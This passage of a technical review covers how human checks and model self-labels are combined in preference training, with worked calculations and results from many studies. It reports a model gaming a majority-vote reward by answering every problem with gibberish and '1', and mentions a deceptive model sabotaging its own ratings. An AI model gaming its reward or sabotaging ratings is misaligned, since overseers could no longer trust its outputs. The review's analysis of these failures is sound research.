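A further run collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This raised total accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters in the first run. But people who had already taken part could join this run, so the two-point gain combines the effects of evidence and practice.

A later wave of experiments suggests that practice was important. By then, unassisted raters scored 74.1% individually on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's ratings gave a total accuracy of 90.3%, and showing them evidence raised it only to 90.5%. (Some of the improvement may come from better raters being more likely to return.)

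These practised raters' accuracy fell to 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence. The better people are at a task, the more accuracy they lose by following an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time. A project that tests its labelling interface on new annotators may therefore need to test it again after a few months.

Jain and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so their study doesn't show whether labels that are two or three points more accurate produce a better model. Kozal and Woźniak's filter showed that cleaner labels don't guarantee one.

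Training could also weaken the confidence score that decides which samples people see. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO made Qwen3-4B's confidence less well calibrated, while supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels produced well-calibrated confidence. The DPO pairs were unusual, since the rejected answer was an empty string on two of the tasks. Even so, if a method retrains with DPO every round, people's advantage on the doubtful samples may not last from one round to the next.

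### Pairs with two wrong answers

Fact-checking a sentence has two possible outcomes, so reversing a wrong rating always corrects it. But both answers in a preference pair can be wrong. If the vote ranks 42 above 48 and the correct answer is 36, neither confirming nor reversing that order supplies a correct solution.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyse what a model can learn from such data. If the chosen answers to a prompt follow the distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answers follow $\pi_l$, and the two are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

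$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$, DPO triples the probability, before rescaling, of an answer that is chosen three times as often as it is rejected. An answer that never appears in the data has no chosen-to-rejected ratio, and Pan and colleagues prove that DPO then leaves its probability unchanged, however good the answer is. The proof treats each answer separately, but in a real network all answers share parameters, so training on two wrong solutions can still change the probability of a correct one.

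Experiments show that a model can improve by training on pairs of wrong answers. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained Llama3-8B on 4,000 such pairs, with the less wrong answer of each pair as the chosen one. In the best cases, 7.0% of answers became correct, and the remaining wrong ones moved up to 9.0% closer to correct. The tasks partly explain this, because a wrong answer can be mostly right. For example, one task asks the model to fill in three blanks, and a wrong answer may have two of them correct.

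The difficulty is recognizing which of two wrong answers is less wrong. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the training pairs and kept those with the largest difference in score. Across their tests, the best labelling method reached an accuracy of 70.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Voting, which ranks wrong answers by how often they recur, was right only about 56% of the time, so it gives little guidance when both answers are wrong.

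For mathematics, the benefit of such pairs looks small. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on another model's solutions, comparing four kinds of pair drawn from the same 3,500 problems. Pairs that preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one worked best, raising accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Pairs of two incorrect solutions helped least but still raised it to 71.9%.

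That gain cannot be credited to the labels, because pairs in which an incorrect solution was marked as better than a correct one also improved the model, and by more than pairs of two incorrect solutions did. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, independent of the final answer. Another possibility is that almost any DPO training on these solutions helps this model a little, whichever solution is labelled as better.

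When both answers in a pair are wrong, the checker can look for a correct one among the model's other attempts, since the model may have reached the right answer without enough votes to win. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and that attempt can become the chosen answer. If none is correct, the checker has to write a solution, which takes much more work than comparing two answers, or drop the pair. The labelling form must therefore ask whether each answer is correct as well as which is better.

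### Pairs on which people disagree

For some pairs, neither ranking is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. It counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, as were 24% in HelpSteer2.

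The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed, often finding several reasons for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts were a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which one annotator might catch and another miss, were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

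A model's 55% confidence that one answer in a pair is better may be accurate, because 55% of people may prefer that answer. One annotator's label would then disagree with the majority 45% of the time. The majority of five annotators would match the wider population only 59% of the time, and it would take about 270 people to reach 95%. If an acquisition function selects the pairs the model is least sure of, part of the oracle budget will go to pairs like this, where the label depends more on the annotator than on the answers.

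Confidence doesn't reliably identify contested pairs either. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score one answer above the other about as decisively when people disagree as when they agree. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. If a method measures confidence by the reward margin, many contested pairs will clear the threshold and keep their self-labels.

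The labelling form can make this worse if it has no option for a tie, because annotators then have to choose one answer even when they see no difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained on these forced choices will misjudge how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping every annotator's label and training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. This made the model considerably better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, raising AUROC by 0.16. The method requires several labels per pair, so with three annotators for each, CoAct's 300 oracle labels per round would cover only 100 pairs.

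### A stricter check

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach when building the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, concentrating on pairs with a clear answer. Their annotators prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded any pair they couldn't decide. For each remaining pair, they corrected the language models' description and guideline, then used both to judge the answers.

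The protocol requires annotators to check factual claims with a search engine. For code, they have a language model run the program and confirm that it works. They may consult other language models, including specialized ones for mathematics, but must make the decision themselves. Labelling a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months.

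To see which parts of the protocol mattered, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Description and guideline as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

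Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain from the simplest kind of annotation could be noise, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for that. The same people produced much more useful labels when they had the means to check the answers, so human labels aren't a fixed standard of quality.

Annotators without language-model tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while language models given retrieved examples matched them on 93% and 84%. If the verified labels are right, having people without tools correct these models' labels would on average make the labels worse. However, the comparison somewhat favours the language models, because annotators had used such models to produce the verified labels.

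To save time, the protocol had language models judge many answers correct or incorrect in advance, and annotators could see those verdicts as they read the answers. This looks risky because similar assistance led to over-reliance in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The ban on full reliance may help, but it is only an instruction, and warnings were not enough to prevent over-reliance among the Prolific raters. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often their annotators accepted a wrong verdict.

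They acknowledge that a fixed guideline can suppress minority preferences. Discarding undecidable pairs makes the remaining labels more reliable but reduces coverage, so the reward model gets less guidance on requests where good answers differ in style or emphasis.

### When the model outperforms its checkers

As models improve, $a$ rises on the samples sent to people, and it may overtake $h$. One response is to lower the confidence threshold and send people only the samples on which they still do better than the model. With two possible verdicts, a well-calibrated model is right half the time when its confidence is 50%, so anyone who does better than chance on those samples can still improve the labels.

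But there will be fewer such samples. In the fact-checking study, they made up 15% of the total. If that share fell to 3% and people kept their lead of 10.8 points, checking would add only 0.3 points to overall accuracy. People may not keep that lead, because the samples a better model still finds hard could be ones where people can only guess. The AI in that study was also built on a model from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer errors for the same raters to correct.

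On some tasks, ordinary annotators may already be less reliable than language models. Liu and colleagues found this with their annotators on mathematics and code, where few people are expert in every topic. For preference pairs in these subjects, the useful checks are specialists, tests that run the code, and answer keys, which many of the training experiments already use in place of a person.

It also becomes harder to notice when people have lost their advantage over the model. Measuring $h$ and $a$ requires labels more reliable than either, and Jain and colleagues expect experts to find such labels harder to produce as models improve. If the people who provide the reference labels are less accurate than the model, correct model answers that they fail to recognize will count as errors. The measurement could then make human checking look beneficial after the checking has begun to make the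 labels worse.

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved. Models have uneven abilities and may fail on problems where people do well. A model capable of deception might sabotage its own ratings, which is a reason for human supervision even when people are less accurate on average. They also argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI on questions of human preference.

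That last argument applies to the people whose preferences are at stake, but less clearly to annotators who label on their behalf. Annotators disagree so often that a model could predict a particular user's choices better than a randomly chosen annotator would. In that case, it would be more worthwhile to pay for asking that user directly.

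## Training on verified and self-made labels together

After the oracle has checked some of the pairs, a combined method has a small set with verified labels and a larger set with only self-labels. It can treat both kinds of label alike, give the verified labels more weight, or use the verified labels to estimate the error in the self-labels and correct for it.

### One pool and one loss

CoAct gives oracle-labelled and self-labelled pairs the same weight in training. In the fourth round on GSM8K, it trained Llama3-8B on 300 oracle-labelled pairs and 734 self-labelled ones. Each round trains only on its own pairs, so the 900 oracle labels from the first three rounds have no further direct effect. Muldrew and colleagues instead train on all the labels collected so far.

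The loss is DPO with an added likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big) + \alpha\,|y_w| \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big]$$

Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 1. The minus sign before the likelihood term in their paper is probably a misprint, because it would train the model to make chosen answers less likely. The paper also multiplies the log-probability by $|y_w|$, the length of the chosen answer, which is odd. The log-probability is already a sum over tokens, so this gives a 200-token solution about four times the weight of a 100-token one.

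The likelihood term keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely during training. DPO alone can't ensure this, because its loss depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other. For example, the loss is the same whether the chosen answer stays as likely as before and the rejected one becomes ten times less likely, or the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one twenty times less likely. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse. This is a particular risk in mathematics, where two solutions to a problem often share many steps, so making the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

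The drawback is that the likelihood term treats every label as correct. DPO's gradient shrinks once the model firmly ranks a pair in the labelled order, but the likelihood term keeps training the model to reproduce the chosen answer. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the model learns to write one of them.

### Repeating human labels and leaving out doubtful ones

RLTHF changes the mix in two ways before training its next reward model. Amplification repeats each human-labelled pair, usually four times, which has the same effect as multiplying its loss by four. Back-off leaves out self-labelled pairs near the knee of the reward-margin curve, where labels are less reliable, and a higher back-off ratio leaves out more of them.

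An invented example shows why a method may need both. Suppose the labelling model makes the same mistake on 40 similar pairs, and people correct eight of them. If nothing else separates the pairs, the reward model learns the proportion of correct labels:

| Training set | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Probability given to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mix | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Human labels repeated four times | 32 | 32 | 50% |
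| Half of the self-labels left out | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| Both | 32 | 16 | 67% |

Only the combination raises the probability above 50%. The reward model then ranks all 40 pairs correctly, including the ones people never checked, and the remaining wrong labels get negative margins in the next round.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran their ablation on both datasets, using the same number of human labels in each version. The table shows the reward model's accuracy by round, with neither technique and with both.

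| Round | HH-RLHF, neither | HH-RLHF, both | TL;DR, neither | TL;DR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 74.4% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 75.3% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 87.7% | 76.0% | 83.7% |

On HH-RLHF, about 8,000 human labels raised accuracy by less than a point when the method simply mixed them with self-made labels. The ablation switched off back-off and amplification together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In a separate test with back-off on, the version without amplification improved more slowly at first but made larger gains in later rounds. That suggests back-off accounts for much of the difference.

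Repeating human labels eight times also worked less well than repeating them four times, probably because the reward model overfitted to them. A high back-off ratio helped early on, when many self-labels were wrong, but later it removed too much useful data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a high repeat count and a high back-off ratio, then lowering both as human labels accumulate.

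Amplification, which repeats each human label four times, also repeats any mistakes in those labels. The experiments hardly tested this, because the researchers had cleaned the "human" labels beforehand. Amplification could do more harm with labels from ordinary annotators.

### How much a noisy label is worth

The right weight for a self-label depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose, for example, that many pairs test whether people prefer the shorter of two answers, and the oracle chooses the shorter one with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. If we score each choice of the shorter answer as +1 and the longer as −1, the oracle's labels average $2\delta$, with a variance close to 1.

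Now suppose a self-label is the oracle's label with a random chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Its average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,2\delta - \varepsilon\,2\delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\,2\delta$$

The flips weaken the signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ but leave the variance about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, so one self-label is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ oracle labels. With $N_o$ oracle labels and $N_s$ self-labels, the effective sample size is

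$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_o + N_s(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

Xu and colleagues use this formula for CoAct. In round four on GSM8K, the oracle disagreed with about 19% of Llama3-8B's labels. At that error rate, the 734 self-labels count as about 280 oracle labels, which brings the total, including the oracle's own labels, to about 580. If 40% were wrong, the self-labels would count as only 29, and if 50% were wrong, they would count as zero.

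To reach this total, the method has to give each self-label a weight of $1-2\varepsilon$. With a weight $w$, the effective sample size in the same example is

$$\frac{\big(N_o + w(1-2\varepsilon)N_s\big)^2}{N_o + w^2 N_s}$$

CoAct gives every label the same weight, so $w = 1$. The table shows the number of oracle labels that would be equivalent to the combined set of 300 oracle labels and 734 self-labels.

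| Self-labels wrong | Oracle labels only | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 300 | 551 | 582 |
| 32.5% | 300 | 300 | 390 |
| 40% | 300 | 193 | 329 |

Weighting self-labels and verified labels equally does little harm when 19% of the self-labels are wrong. Above an error rate of about 32%, adding self-labels at full weight does more harm than good, even though they are still more accurate than guesses.

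With the best weights, an oracle label counts $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as much as a self-label with error rate $\varepsilon$, or 1.6 times as much at 19% and five times at 40%. RLTHF's factor of four would suit self-labels that are wrong 37.5% of the time. Prasad and colleagues' weight, the difference between two answers' vote shares, follows the same logic. It equals exactly $1-2\varepsilon$ if a problem has only two candidate answers and their vote shares equal their chances of being right.

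Knowing which self-labels are reliable also helps. If half of the 734 were always right and the other half were wrong 38% of the time, the average error rate would still be 19%. But a method that could tell the two halves apart and weight them accordingly would get the equivalent of about 390 oracle labels from them instead of 280.

### The theorem for mixed labels

Xu and colleagues use the effective sample size in a theorem about the trained model. They define its gap as how far it falls short of the best possible model in expected reward, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The theorem states that

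$$\frac{\text{Gap}_{\text{oracle only}}}{\text{Gap}_{\text{mixed}}} \ge \sqrt{1 + \frac{N_s(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 300 oracle labels and 734 self-labels, 19% of which are wrong, the right-hand side is 1.39, so the model trained only on oracle labels would have a gap at least 39% larger. The right-hand side is above 1 for any error rate below 50%, which would mean that self-labels always help if they are better than guessing, but the proof doesn't establish this.

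One problem is the direction of an inequality. The proof relies on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels can determine the model's parameters. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the oracle prefers the first answer in a pair. Relative to an oracle label on the same pair, a self-label with random flips carries this share of the information:

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tilde\mu(1-\tilde\mu)}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\mu$$

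The fraction is 1 when $\mu$ is 50% and smaller otherwise, so a self-label is worth *at most* $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ oracle labels. The first lemma in the proof says this correctly. The difference is large for pairs with a clear answer:

| Chance that the oracle prefers the better answer | Worth of 734 self-labels, 19% wrong | Worth of 734 self-labels, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 282 | 29 |
| 90% | 135 | 11 |
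| 99% | 18 | 1 |

An oracle with an answer key almost always prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one, so many math pairs are closer to the bottom row than to the top.

The proof can bound the trained model's error only if the labels carry at least a certain amount of information, but the second lemma uses the first lemma's maximum as the exact amount. A weaker guarantee is possible if no preference is more lopsided than 90 to 10. Each self-label is then worth at least 36% of the maximum, and at a 19% error rate the self-labels together are worth at least about 100 oracle labels.

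Even with that repair, the final step of the proof would fail. It divides an upper limit on one gap by an upper limit on the other, but the ratio of the limits doesn't determine the ratio of the gaps. If the limits are 10 for oracle-only training and 7 for mixed training, the actual gaps could be 3 and 5, so the mixed model could be worse.

The assumptions don't fit CoAct either. The proof requires both sets of pairs to be drawn at random from the same source, but CoAct sends the most doubtful and most unfamiliar problems to the oracle and keeps self-labels on the rest. The proof also assumes that self-labels are equally likely to be wrong on every question and that the training method accounts for this error rate, which CoAct's loss does not include. When 40% of self-labels are wrong, the theorem guarantees a small improvement, whereas CoAct's equal weights would reduce the effective sample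 size from 300 to 193 in the simple example above.

The first lemma still limits how much self-labels can contribute. If errors are random and occur at the same rate $\varepsilon$ on all pairs, no training method can get more than $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much information from a self-label as from an oracle label, so 734 self-labels with 19% errors can't replace more than about 280 oracle labels on the same pairs.

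### Errors that do not average out

A model's mistakes usually depend on the question. Suppose 19% of the problems involve two successive discounts, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. These mistakes affect training very differently from random mistakes at the same 19% rate.

If the 300 oracle labels are a random sample, about 57 of them concern discount problems, as do 139 self-labels. If the self-labelling errors were random, about 113 of those self-labels would be right, and 87% of all labels on discount problems would favour the better answer. With the systematic error, all 139 are wrong and only 29% of the labels favour the better answer, even though the oracle labels alone would have taught the model the right order. Ten times as many self-labels would lower that share to 4%.

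Methods for learning with noisy labels often assume random errors. If $\varepsilon$ is known, a corrected loss can remove their effect on average:

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss gives each label more weight and subtracts some of the loss for the reverse label, so that in expectation it equals the loss on the true label. On the discount problems, where every label is wrong, this correction pushes the model even harder towards the wrong answer.

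Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally correct the biases in the AI labels and may even reinforce them. Correcting these biases requires measuring where the human and AI labels differ.

### Using oracle labels to measure the bias

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines many model predictions with a small random sample of trusted labels. For example, if self-labels favour the longer answer in 70% of a large pool, the oracle might check 300 random pairs. On those pairs, the self-labels favour the longer answer 72% of the time and the oracle does so 57% of the time. The self-labels are biased towards longer answers by about 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole pool is 70 − 15 = 55%. This is lower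 than the 57% from the oracle labels alone because the sample happened to contain slightly more pairs where the self-labels favour the longer answer than the pool does.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO. With $\ell$ for the DPO loss on one pair, their debiased loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{self-labelled}} \ell(\text{self-label}) + \frac{1}{N_o}\sum_{\text{checked}} \big[\ell(\text{oracle label}) - \ell(\text{self-label})\big]$$

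The second sum estimates how much the self-labels distort the loss and removes that distortion. It requires both the model's label and the oracle's label for every checked pair. A combined method already has both, because the model labels each pair before the oracle sees it. If the checked answers came from a different model, each term also needs a weight that reflects how likely the current model is to write those answers.

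*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss to train image generators and shows how it treats individual pairs. For example, if the oracle checks a quarter of the pool, each checked pair represents itself and three unchecked pairs. When the oracle's label and the self-label agree, the pair counts once. When they disagree, the loss adds four copies of the oracle's label and subtracts three copies of the self-label, which cancels the same mistake on the three unchecked pairs. RLTHF's amplification also uses a factor of four, but it repeats every human label, including those that agree with the model.

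Subtracting a label could leave the loss without a minimum, because a network large enough to memorize the pair could keep lowering its loss by making that label ever less likely.

### What the correction costs in precision

The correction adds noise of its own, because a small sample determines it. For a simple estimate such as the share of pairs where the longer answer is better, one can scale the correction by a factor $\lambda$:

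$$\text{estimate} = \bar z_{\text{oracle}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar z_{\text{self, unchecked}} - \bar z_{\text{self, checked}}\big)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the share of labels that favour the longer answer. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the oracle labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it applies the full correction, as the debiased DPO loss does.

For 300 oracle labels, 734 self-labels with 19% random errors, and a true share near 50%, the full correction is only as precise as 257 oracle labels, so the self-labels make the estimate worse. With the best value, $\lambda = 0.44$, it is as precise as about 413 oracle labels, and even an unlimited supply of self-labels would raise that to only about 487. The theorem's effective sample size is higher, at 582, because it assumes the errors are random instead of using oracle labels to measure them.

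### Tests of the corrected loss

Xia and colleagues tested their method by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. They used GPT-4o-mini's preferences as the true labels, flipped 40% of them at random to simulate a biased AI judge, and restored the true labels on a random fifth of the pairs. A model trained on this mix without debiasing beat the starting model in 83.9% of comparisons. Using the debiased loss raised that to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training only on true labels.

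The result is less informative about bias than it looks, because the simulated judge made only random errors. About 32% of the labels in the mix were wrong, so on a pair with a clear answer, DPO would stop widening the gap between the two answers once the model gave the better one a 68% chance of being preferred. The debiased loss lets the model learn a stronger preference, but a lower $\beta$ might have produced some of the same improvement.

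The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. With 40% random errors, the calculation for a simple share suggests that the full correction would be less precise than those true labels alone. The flipped labels may therefore have added nothing.

Pham and colleagues made this comparison in their tests with images. They had 1,250 pairs labelled by humans and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both text and images. The table gives PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the images, for two image generators and two training sets.

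| Training data | SD1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| Human and AI labels, plain mix | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| Human and AI labels, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

The correction helped on FiFA but made little difference on HPDv2. Even the FiFA gains are hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced Qwen with CLIP, an older model whose labels matched people's only about half the time, SD1.5 trained with the corrected loss still scored 21.90 on FiFA, up from 21.76. Labels no better than guesses should add almost no information, so most of that gain probably came from something else, such as variation between training runs. With SDXL, the CLIP labels produced no gain over human labels alone.

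There is better evidence that the corrected loss protects against too many bad labels. With about 1,200 human-labelled pairs and SD1.5, the plain mix scored highest, 21.82, with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. The corrected loss stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of AI labels grew. This fits the calculation above, in which extra self-labels soon stop adding much precision.

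The correction helped less when the image generator labelled its own pairs, adding 0.05 points for SD1.5 and 0.02 for SDXL on FiFA. Pham and colleagues say the likely cause is that a labelling model already trained on the checked pairs may have memorized their human labels. It then appears to make no mistakes on those pairs, so the correction shrinks to zero while its mistakes on other pairs remain. A combined method can avoid this by using fresh pairs each round and saving the self-labels before training on the oracle's answers.

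### Choosing the checked pairs without losing the correction

The corrections above assume that the oracle checks a random sample, which CoAct's oracle does not. As with estimating an error rate, the remedy is to give every pair $i$ a known probability $\pi_i$ of going to the oracle, and divide by it. For a pool of $N$ pairs, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\text{self-label}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{checked}} \frac{\ell(\text{oracle label}) - \ell(\text{self-label})}{\pi_i}$$

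This loss can keep doubtful pairs that CoAct would drop, because it corrects their self-labels on average. Its variance is higher when an error occurs on a pair that the oracle was unlikely to check.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to choose such probabilities. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, estimates a statistical quantity rather than training a language model. In one example, they measure how hedging words affect the politeness of online requests. Two AI models score each request, and a person can either give the true score or say which of the two AI scores is closer to it.

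The comparison costs less than a true score but carries less information, because both AI scores can be far off.

The method starts with a small set of fully labelled samples, which it uses to estimate how precise the final result would be under different labelling plans. It then gives each remaining sample a probability of receiving a true score, a comparison or no human label, choosing the probabilities that give the most precise result within the budget. It uses comparisons only if they add enough information to justify their price. It always needs some true scores, because without them the estimate would not approach the true value even with a very large sample.

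When combining the labels, the method scales the contribution of the AI scores and comparisons, much as $\lambda$ does in the simple example. If they predict poorly, their contribution shrinks, and in large samples the result is at least as precise as one from the weighted true scores alone.

Every sample needs some chance of receiving a true score. Dong and colleagues suggest a minimum probability as low as one in a million to avoid dividing by zero, but a label selected at that probability would count a million times and could outweigh all the others. Preference training would need a much higher minimum. At one in sixteen, CoAct would check about 46 of its 734 self-labelled pairs even if none looked suspicious.

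## What happens over repeated rounds of self-labelling

After each round, a combined method uses the model it has just trained to label the next batch of pairs. Those labels depend on the ones the model learned from, including the wrong ones. Training on a majority answer makes that answer more likely, so the model's attempts agree more often in the next round, whether or not the majority was right. The consistency score can therefore rise while becoming less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

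### How a wrong majority grows

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a math problem in 40% of its attempts and the correct answer in 30%, with the remaining attempts spread across different answers. Suppose also that the wrong answer wins every vote, and that each round of training doubles its weight relative to all other answers.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Chance that the wrong answer gets at least 4 of 8 votes |
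|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 41% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 78% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 96% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | over 99% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% | over 99% |

If the two answers' starting percentages had been swapped, the same training would have raised the correct answer from 40% to 91%, and the vote counts would look the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when reinforcement learning rewards agreement with the majority, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

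Wrong votes need not do much harm at first, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards track rewards based on verified answers. One reason they might is that a wrong vote can still judge most attempts correctly. Suppose a wrong answer wins with only 20% of the attempts, 10% are correct, and the other 70% are various other wrong answers. The vote rewards the wrong 20% and fails to reward the correct 10%, but it rightly gives nothing to the remaining 70%. This protection is lost as more attempts agree on the wrong answer, and in the last row of the table the vote misjudges 95% of attempts.

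### Reinforcement learning on the model's own votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied repeated self-labelling over hundreds of training steps in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer and 0 if it didn't. The updated model then generated the labels for new problems in the same way. The researchers trained on three sets of problems and used separate competition problems to compare the results with reinforcement learning that based rewards on the correct answers.

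| Training problems | Number | Result of training on votes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About as good as correct answers, but collapse after more than two passes |
| Past AIME competitions | 919 | About as good as correct answers over ten passes |
| DAPO (mostly competition problems) | 17,398 | Peak at 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with correct answers, then collapse |

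Training on votes raised the model's accuracy to a peak of roughly double its original level with all three sets. On DAPO, accuracy began to fall before the model had seen every problem once, since 600 steps cover only 9,600 problems.

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earned the full reward because all 32 solutions agreed. The reward jumped just as test accuracy fell, and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. The penalty for moving away was far too weak to prevent this. Under the exact solution behind DPO, a reward of 1 with a penalty strength of 0.001 allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

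A developer can see both warning signs without oracle labels. They could also count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated problems, which would quickly expose this particular collapse. None of these checks would reveal a model that grows more certain of a different wrong answer to each problem.

The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH. Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

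- **Stopping early.** Test accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Holding out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on all the problems once, and training used those votes throughout. This was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. A model that answers 1 to everything earns little under fixed labels, because the labels no longer change with the model.
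- **Training on easy problems.** The researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the original model was most often right, or on which its votes agreed most. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and accuracy came close to that from training on correct answers to the whole set.

The easy problems may have only delayed the collapse. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, so the model could gain little by gaming the vote and also had little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still lead to collapse.

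### Rewarding certainty instead of votes

A model can also reinforce its own confidence without a vote. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three rewards that measure how certain a model is as it writes. One, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the answer.

Such a reward favours whatever is already likely. In a simplified model with one adjustable score for each of $n$ options, increasing self-certainty changes each score in proportion to

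$$\pi(y) - \frac{1}{n}$$

With four options at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first two scores go up and the last two go down, regardless of which options are correct. The researchers prove, under similar simplifications, that all three rewards make the model's output less varied.

The training set had 7,500 MATH problems, and each step used 128 problems with eight solutions to each. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems under the self-certainty reward.

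| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The decline is less general than this table suggests. With a reward based on the entropy of each token, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% after 60 steps and was still at 78.8% after 80. But Qwen2.5-3B broke down completely within 40 steps under the same reward. The outcome evidently depends on the model and the reward as well as the number of steps.

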